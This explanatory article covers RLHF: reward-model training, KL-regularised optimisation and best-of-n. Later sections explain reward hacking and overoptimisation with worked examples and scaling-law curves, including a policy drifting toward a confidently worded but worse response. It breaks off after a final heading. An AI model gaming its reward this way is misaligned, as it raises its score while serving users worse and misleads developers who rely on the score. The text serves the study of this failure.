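# Learning the best policy from trajectory preferences, and why RLHF reward models can be exploited

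## What is RLHF, and why does it train a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Raters pick the better output from each of many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any output a numerical score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher.

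The method first worked at scale on tasks outside language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summarizing Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models to follow general requests. The main stages have changed little since then, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still present them as standard for large language models.

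### A conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning begins with a decision process, which specifies the situations an agent can be in (*states*), the choices it can make in each state (*actions*), and what follows from each choice. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use the finite-horizon version, in which every episode lasts a fixed number of steps H. An opening state comes from a distribution ρ. The policy picks an action, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state, and the cycle repeats until step H. The whole record, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), is a *trajectory*. Each step earns a reward r(s, a), and the best policy π* has the highest expected total:

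$$r(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h), \qquad \pi^\star=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\,[\,r(\tau)\,]$$

Suppose a user wants help with a tax form and the model replies five times. The state is everything the two have written so far, and the action is the model's next reply. The transition is the user's response, which the model can influence but not control. H is 5, ρ is the distribution of users' opening requests, and the trajectory is the complete conversation. A question about the user's residency in the first reply may not help until the fourth, so working out which reply deserves credit is a separate problem.

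Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, divide the same text more finely, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action. Given "The color of the sky", the policy adds "is", then "blue", and each new state is the old text plus one more token. The transition rule is therefore completely known, but the reward is missing because there is no ready-made score for how good a sentence is.

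Most RLHF work on language models treats the prompt x as the state and the full response y as a single action, rather than treating each token as an action or the whole conversation as an episode. The episode ends after the response, so H = 1. Ouyang and colleagues set up InstructGPT's training this way.

### From demonstrations to optimisation

In the first stage of training InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The later stages start from this supervised model. Researchers also use it as the *reference policy*, π_ref, to measure how far the model drifts during later training.

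Raters then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36, minus any ties. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch.

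The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs a single number for a prompt and response together, instead of probabilities for the next token. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

The last stage uses the reward model to get higher-scoring responses from the policy, usually in one of two ways. The first is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring responses more likely while limiting the size of each update. The second is *best-of-n*, which samples n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it requires extra computation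 every time it is used because each answer requires n responses.

### Turning choices into scores

A comparison says which response won and nothing about the margin. To get scores out of wins, RLHF borrows a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

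$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose one reply about the tax form scores 2 and another scores 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first reply about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

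Training runs the formula backwards. Let r̂ be the reward model's score, y_w the response the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected. The reward model's parameters move to reduce the average of

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset, which is the same as maximising the likelihood of the raters' actual choices. With a predicted gap of 1, a rater who picks the higher-scoring reply adds a loss of 0.31. A rater who picks the other adds 1.31, and training pulls the two scores together. If 73 raters in 100 choose the first reply, the pushes balance at a gap of 1.

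The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. In statistical terms, comparisons identify only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

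Bradley–Terry makes a strong assumption about raters. It implies that they almost never choose the worse item when the reward gap is 5, but tired or hurried people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the gap. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had been equally hard and the raters had judged independently, each rater would have picked the more popular response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate of the noise in the labels.

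### What the policy maximises

A policy trained on the scores alone would be free to write anything at all that scored well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

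The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) writes it out for RLHF as an average of log probability ratios, taken over responses that the trained policy produces:

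$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time, and the trained policy gives the first answer 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. It would be 0 if the trained policy still gave each answer half the time, and 0.69 if it always gave the first.

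How much the KL penalty restrains the policy depends heavily on β. For a fixed prompt, the policy that solves the objective exactly gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference policy uses each of the two earlier replies, which score 2 and 1, half the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy uses the better one 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, and at that value the optimal policy uses it practically always. Even a score gap of 0.1, on which raters would split 52.5 to 47.5, would raise the better reply's share above 99%. A slight preference in the scores can therefore become a near-certain choice in the optimal policy, though actual training stops well short of that optimum.

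Best-of-n has no β, but n similarly controls how far it diverges from the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes this divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value in the paper. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many drafts.

### Why not use people's judgements directly?

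RLHF trains a reward model because nobody can write down the reward for most of what users ask of a language model. Some tasks are easier, since a program can check whether a chess engine won. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer can write a function of the robot's sensors that roughly tracks success, but the robot will often find a way to score well on it while leaving the table dirty. For summarisation, people had already written a measure called ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries against ROUGE and against a learned reward model, people preferred the results from the reward model.

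Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of absolute scores, such as marks out of ten, because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent. They also tested whether comparisons lose information that training needs, by fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of a simulated rater's choices. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the scale of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

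Comparing behaviours is also easier than demonstrating them. Few people could steer a one-legged simulated robot through a backflip by hand, but most people can say which of two clips looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues trained that behaviour with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

A reward model also reduces the number of judgements people have to make. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and every trial needs a score. The 2017 Atari experiments ran for 50 million timesteps, and raters took three to five seconds to compare two clips of 25 timesteps each. Judging all the play once would have taken about a million comparisons and some 1,100 hours for one game. With a reward model scoring the play, 5,500 comparisons, or about six hours of rating, were enough for substantial learning on most of the games. Those comparisons covered about 0.5% of the play, and the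 labels for a run cost about as much as the computing.

For InstructGPT in 2022, human raters read about as many responses as later needed scores in one run of reinforcement learning. The raters ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, so they read somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 responses. Reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 episodes, each of which needed a score, on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

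A reward model saves human labeling because it can be reused and can score responses as soon as they are generated. OpenAI used one reward model to train policies of three sizes, each with two versions of the objective, which makes about 1.5 million scored responses if every run had the full number of episodes. People could not have scored these responses in advance, because the policy changes as it trains and generates new responses along the way. No team of raters could score thousands of responses an hour for as long as a run lasts. Best-of-n is even less practical with human raters, who would have to read 60,000 drafts to choose one reply.

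### The policy learns from an estimate

The price of this saving is that a fitted model now answers questions that nobody put to a rater. How far one can trust its answers depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the collected data include the behaviour that a good policy would show. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures it by the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the data contain them:

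$$C^\star=\max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{\star}(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)}$$

Here d* is the best policy's frequency of visits and d^b is the frequency in the data. A C* of 1 means the data match the best policy, and higher values mean worse coverage. Suppose the best policy would answer 40% of vague requests with a clarifying question, but only 2% of the responses in the data do so. The ratio is 20, so the data contain one-twentieth as many examples of clarifying questions as the same amount of data from the best policy would. If no response in the data asks a question, C* is infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that consistent improvement from the data alone is impossible.

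Some work on RLHF, such as *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025), averages the ratio over the better policy's own behaviour instead of taking the maximum, which gives about 8.4 in the same example. On either definition, the amount of data needed to find the best policy depends on how well the data covers it. KL divergence can make the same mismatch look small. In this example, the KL divergence between the best policy and the data is only 0.9 nats, because the logarithm shrinks a twentyfold ratio to 3 before it is averaged.

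Most of the responses compared to train InstructGPT's reward model came from supervised models, and some came from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore had the most data on the kind of response that further training would move away from. It also made errors on familiar kinds of responses. When Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models predicted those raters' choices 72% of the time and the remaining group's choices 70% of the time. The raters disagreed with each other often enough that much higher accuracy was hardly possible.

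*The Importance of Online Data* proves that the shortfall in true reward of a policy trained by RLHF is at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the reward model's error and C is a coverage constant for the reference policy. Cutting the error to a quarter halves this bound, but poor coverage makes C larger and can cancel the gain.

The policy is trained to maximise r̂, not the true reward r, and r̂ equals r plus an error that varies from one response to the next. Training can raise r̂ by finding better responses or ones with a large positive error, and both count equally in the objective. If training goes far enough, r̂ can keep rising while r falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

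## Why can an accurate reward model still mislead a policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as the raters. Most of those pairs date from before reinforcement learning, which then changes what the policy writes. A response that was too rare to affect accuracy can become common because its score is high. Training therefore selects for errors that make scores too high, while responses with scores that are too low mostly disappear.

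In *reward hacking*, a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually develops. Early in training, high scores tend to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

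### A policy with three possible responses

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a reference policy answers a prompt with response A 49% of the time, B 49% of the time and C 2% of the time. Their true qualities, meaning the chance that each is acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone. C has far more of this feature (1.0, against 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B), so the scores for A, B and C are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

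The reward model gives its highest score to C, the worst response, yet it looks accurate on the reference policy's output. If a developer tests it on pairs of different responses from that policy, about 92% of the pairs are A against B, which it ranks correctly. The rest involve C, and it ranks all of those incorrectly. Across all the reference policy's responses, the correlation between score and true quality is 0.88.

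As before, the optimal policy weights each reference probability by exp(score/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Gans works out the starting point and the limit as β approaches 0, and the rows in between follow from the same formula.

| | A | B | C | Mean score | True quality | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 92% |
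| β = 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 80% |
| β = 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 20% |
| β = 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 0% |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 | no pairs left |

Mild optimisation helps because probability at first moves mainly from B to A. True quality peaks at a β of about 0.035, when B has almost no probability left. As β falls further, the mean score rises mainly by replacing A with C, which gains 0.02 in score but loses 0.5 in quality. Below a β of about 0.008, the policy is worse than the starting policy, even though its mean score has risen throughout.

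The turning point follows from a short formula. Writing q for true quality and r̂ for the score, the rate at which true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger is

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(q,\hat r)$$

The covariance is positive when higher-scoring responses tend to be better. It is an average over the current policy's responses, so it can turn negative while the covariance on the original data stays well above zero.

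Best-of-n has the same problem. In this example, true quality peaks at 0.844 with four drafts. With 19 drafts, it is lower than with a single draft, because 32% of 19-draft batches contain at least one C, which the reward model always ranks highest.

Making C rarer helps surprisingly little. If its reference probability were one in a million, raters would almost never see it, and the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the reference policy would exceed 99.999%. Quality would still drop below its starting level once β fell below about 0.0016, a fifth of the earlier value, because the exponential in the formula can make up for a very small starting probability.

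*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking to fit this kind of case. A *proxy reward* is any stand-in for the true reward, learned or written by hand, that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead compares the policy with one optimised for the true reward. With the same β for both policies, the shortfall in Gans's example is 0.06 at β = 0.1 and 0.35 at β = 0.005, so the errors leave the policy worse than this benchmark even while true quality is still rising.

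Gans chose these numbers to produce the effect. The example shows that optimisation can still cause harm when the correlation on the original data is good, but not how often real reward models have a response like C, or whether training would find it.

### Where the errors come from

C's score could be too high for any of three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One source of error is noise from limited data. In 1,000 comparisons between responses from the reference policy, only about 39 would compare C with A or B, so a few careless choices could shift C's score noticeably. More comparisons reduce this error.

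Another reason is poor coverage. With only 50 comparisons, about two would involve C, so the reward model would have to score C mainly by the features it shares with other responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep adding text after the extra length has stopped helping. Thousands more comparisons between A and B wouldn't fix this. The data need to include C, or responses that resemble it in the relevant ways.

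The last source of error is systematic mistakes by the raters. They may see C often and prefer it, perhaps because it sounds more certain than A. The reward model then learns their preference correctly, and more comparisons from the same raters only make its estimate of that mistaken preference more precise. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't reveal the mistake, because those labels contain it too. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out this source of error, since a gold reward model, not people, supplied the labels.

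Even a small systematic error in a reward model can badly mislead a policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that gives some reward to a step that is only useful for reaching a goal. In its main example, reaching the goal gives a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a little reward for being at the intermediate step, the agent gets a higher average proxy reward by staying there forever. A tax assistant rewarded slightly for every clarifying question could have a similar incentive to keep asking. The result depends on extreme values for the size of the final reward and the length of the wait, so it shows how harmful small errors can be but not how harmful they usually are.

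### Why independent noise does not reverse progress

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates several ways in which this can happen. In the mildest, *regressional Goodhart*, the score equals the true reward plus noise that has nothing to do with it, r̂ = r + z. Choosing a high score then means choosing partly for quality and partly for luck. If r and z are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with score r̂ is

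$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\hat r]=\mathbb{E}[r]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}\,\big(\hat r-\mathbb{E}[r]-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

Suppose r and z both have mean 0 and variance 1. The fraction is then one half, so half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. The best of four drafts has an average score of 1.46 and an average true reward of 0.73. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The score overstates the reward by more as the number of drafts grows, but the reward keeps rising. If the noise variance were three times the reward variance, only a quarter of each gain would be real, but the reward would still rise.

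The calculation also holds approximately when the noise isn't normal but stays within a narrow range. Errors with heavy tails, where very large values are less rare, can behave differently. It is just as important that the errors be independent of the quality of the responses. In Gans's example, the errors in the scores of A, B and C are −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24, so only the worst response, C, is scored too high.

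Gao and colleagues found that true reward, as measured by their gold reward model, rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. Under the assumptions above, independent noise can't cause such a fall. They attribute it mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation carries the policy outside the reward model's training distribution, where the link between score and quality weakens. This explanation fits well with poor coverage, but it is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not measure this effect separately from that of noise.

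### When can two rewards never disagree?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate when a proxy can be simpler than the true reward but safe to optimise without limit. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

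Their introductory example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher on it than another set while being worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic than to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

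This simple robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but the condition for being unhackable is far stricter when policies can randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that choose actions from the current state alone, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or at least one gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so the expected reward of a mix of two behaviours is the average of their expected rewards, weighted by their shares of the mix.

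Gans's three responses show why this is so demanding. A reward model that scores A and C correctly, at 0.9 and 0.4, but gives B 0.7 instead of 0.6 still ranks every pair of responses correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But consider two policies, one that always gives B and one that flips a coin between A and C. The reward model scores them 0.7 and 0.65, while their true values are 0.6 and 0.65. It ranks the policies in the wrong order, so the reward model and the true reward are a hackable pair.

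Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. The exception is a finite set of policies, such as all the fully deterministic ones. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is a proxy that ranks some policies differently, for example by treating two of them as equal, but never reverses the true order.

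The theorem does not show that optimisation will go wrong. With the reward model that overrates B, full optimisation still ends at A, the best response. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. Nearly every learned reward model would count as hackable under this definition, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide which of two reward models is safer to use.

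### The geometry of the turning point

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why true reward often rises before it falls. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, the possible points form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward function is a direction, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

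If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a step in the proxy's direction inside the solid also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction and has to move along the surface. This new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

With Gans's three responses, the solid is a triangle with corners A, B and C. The optimised policy first moves towards A, then turns along the edge towards C. By Karwowski and colleagues' measure, the angle between Gans's score and true quality is exactly 90 degrees, which means they are unrelated. The correlation was a reassuring 0.88 because it weights responses by how often the reference policy writes them, so C had little effect on it. The angle gives all three responses equal weight.

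Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests to see how often true reward rises and then falls as a policy is optimized for a proxy. The tests used small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew a true reward at random and made proxies by blending it with a second random reward in varying proportions. True reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the tests.

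That figure isn't an estimate for RLHF, because the environments were small enough for a standard planning algorithm to solve and none of the proxies came from human comparisons. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward starts to fall, but nobody can directly calculate the angle between a real reward model and the true reward, because the true reward is unknown.

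### Fixed rewards and very large outcome spaces

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy would need to contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent. In their model, the reward depends only on the final outcome, and the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. If the true reward is to stay above a safety threshold V†, the information I that the proxy carries about the true reward must satisfy

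$$I(r;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\max}}\ \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}\big(\bar V+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\big)\Big)$$

Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best available proxy that contains no information about what the designer wants. p_max is the probability that a capable agent would bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where this probability is highest. It is tiny when there are a vast number of possible outcomes and any particular one is usually out of reach. The proxy then has to identify a great many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

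For example, if V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p_max is one in a billion, the KL term is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit. The rankings for InstructGPT's reward model contained at most about 1.2 million comparisons, so they supplied at most about 1.2 million bits.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. Real reward models are useful because this assumption is false. For example, a comparison between two tax answers gives some information about a third. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, with equal rewards within each group, and argue that the bound can remain enormous if similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future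 work.

RLHF also departs from the model in other ways. Training stops well before a perfect optimum, the KL penalty discourages large changes to the policy, and developers can collect new comparisons. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can help. If there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and a mild condition holds, even a very small amount of information is enough for some proxy, when optimised weakly enough, to do better than the best policy chosen without information. The theorem guarantees that a suitable strength of optimisation exists, but it doesn't give a way to find it for a particular reward model.

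### Accuracy and the speed of training

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be poor to train on. Suppose response A is better than B, B is better than C, and a reward model scores them 0.602, 0.601 and 0.600. It ranks every pair correctly, but it gives a reinforcement-learning algorithm almost no signal, because better responses earn practically the same score as worse ones.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by *reward variance*, or how widely the scores vary across the responses the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This minimum time applies to raising the true reward as well as the reward model's score.

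They also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that increases true reward much faster. The inaccurate one can work if it gives a high score to a good response that the policy already writes fairly often, even if it misranks nearly everything else. The starting policy also matters, because the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. A benchmark that tests a reward model on its own therefore can't fully predict how well that model will work in training.

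Razin and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance worked better than training on the ground-truth reward. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes a policy with a separate parameter for every possible response.

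These results concern how quickly true reward rises, and high variance doesn't prevent it from falling later. In Gans's example, multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. If β were originally 0.05, this would move the policy past the peak of 0.862 to the row where C makes up 69% of its responses.

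## When does further optimisation start to lower true quality?

In Gans's example, anyone can calculate the turning point because the true qualities are known. With a real language model, someone has to judge the output at many strengths of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the raters' actual preference fell as the predicted preference rose. One policy, about 250 nats from its starting point, wrote long, poor summaries full of quirks, although they still gave the rough gist of each post.

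OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically move a policy about 10 nats from its starting point before true quality began to fall. This is only a rough guide. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, and raters still preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones. To find out what moves the turning point, researchers need to measure a whole curve for each combination of reward model, dataset and policy. Each point on a curve needs many human judgements, because neighbouring points differ only slightly.

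### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a *gold reward model*, a large fixed model whose score counts as the true reward. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, with no random errors. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and they kept 10,000 of them for testing.

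They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised policies against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO. They used the gold model to score the results, but not to optimise the policies. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because it stands in for human preferences, which are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

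Best-of-n takes little compute to study this way because one pool of drafts is enough to estimate the whole curve. For example, three drafts form three possible pairs. Best-of-2 selects the draft with the highest proxy score from two of those pairs and the middle draft from the third, so its expected gold score is two-thirds of the top draft's gold score plus one-third of the middle draft's. The same counting works for any n up to the size of the pool.

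The regular rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many prompts, and on a single prompt the score can change erratically. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 drafts it chose an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 drafts it chose an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

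### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measure the distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that these two formulas fit the average gold score R well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they shrink. Each method has its own α and β. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

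Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the peak heights.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
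| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak KL | about 7.4 times the peak KL |

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.0, at a KL of 4 nats, which takes about 150 drafts. With 60,000 drafts, the score would fall to 0.66, losing about a third of the gain.

The conversion from drafts to nats comes from ranking every response the starting policy could write by its proxy score. Let u be a response's position in this ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere, but the best of n drafts has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

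$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log n+(n-1)\log u\big]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n drafts. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

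The calculation assumes that no two drafts are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula in general gives only an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely answers, best-of-n can move it by at most 0.69 nats, however large n is. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, which is negligible for long responses but may not be for a two-word answer. Gao and colleagues' largest distances may therefore be somewhat overstated on prompts with short answers.

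The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried, including one with a finite slope, fitted or extrapolated worse.

Both formulas have a single peak by construction. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the slope of the expected true reward changes sign at most once for best-of-n, which gives some theoretical support for this shape. It calls the turning point the *hacking threshold*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports a rise and fall for standard best-of-n as n increases.

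It is less clear whether the same equations hold for *generative reward models*, which write out a judgement instead of producing only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL for several sizes of policy and reward model, but doesn't fit a law to them. Some of its recorded KL values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and the record of how they were processed is incomplete.

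### Why ten nats can mean different amounts of optimisation

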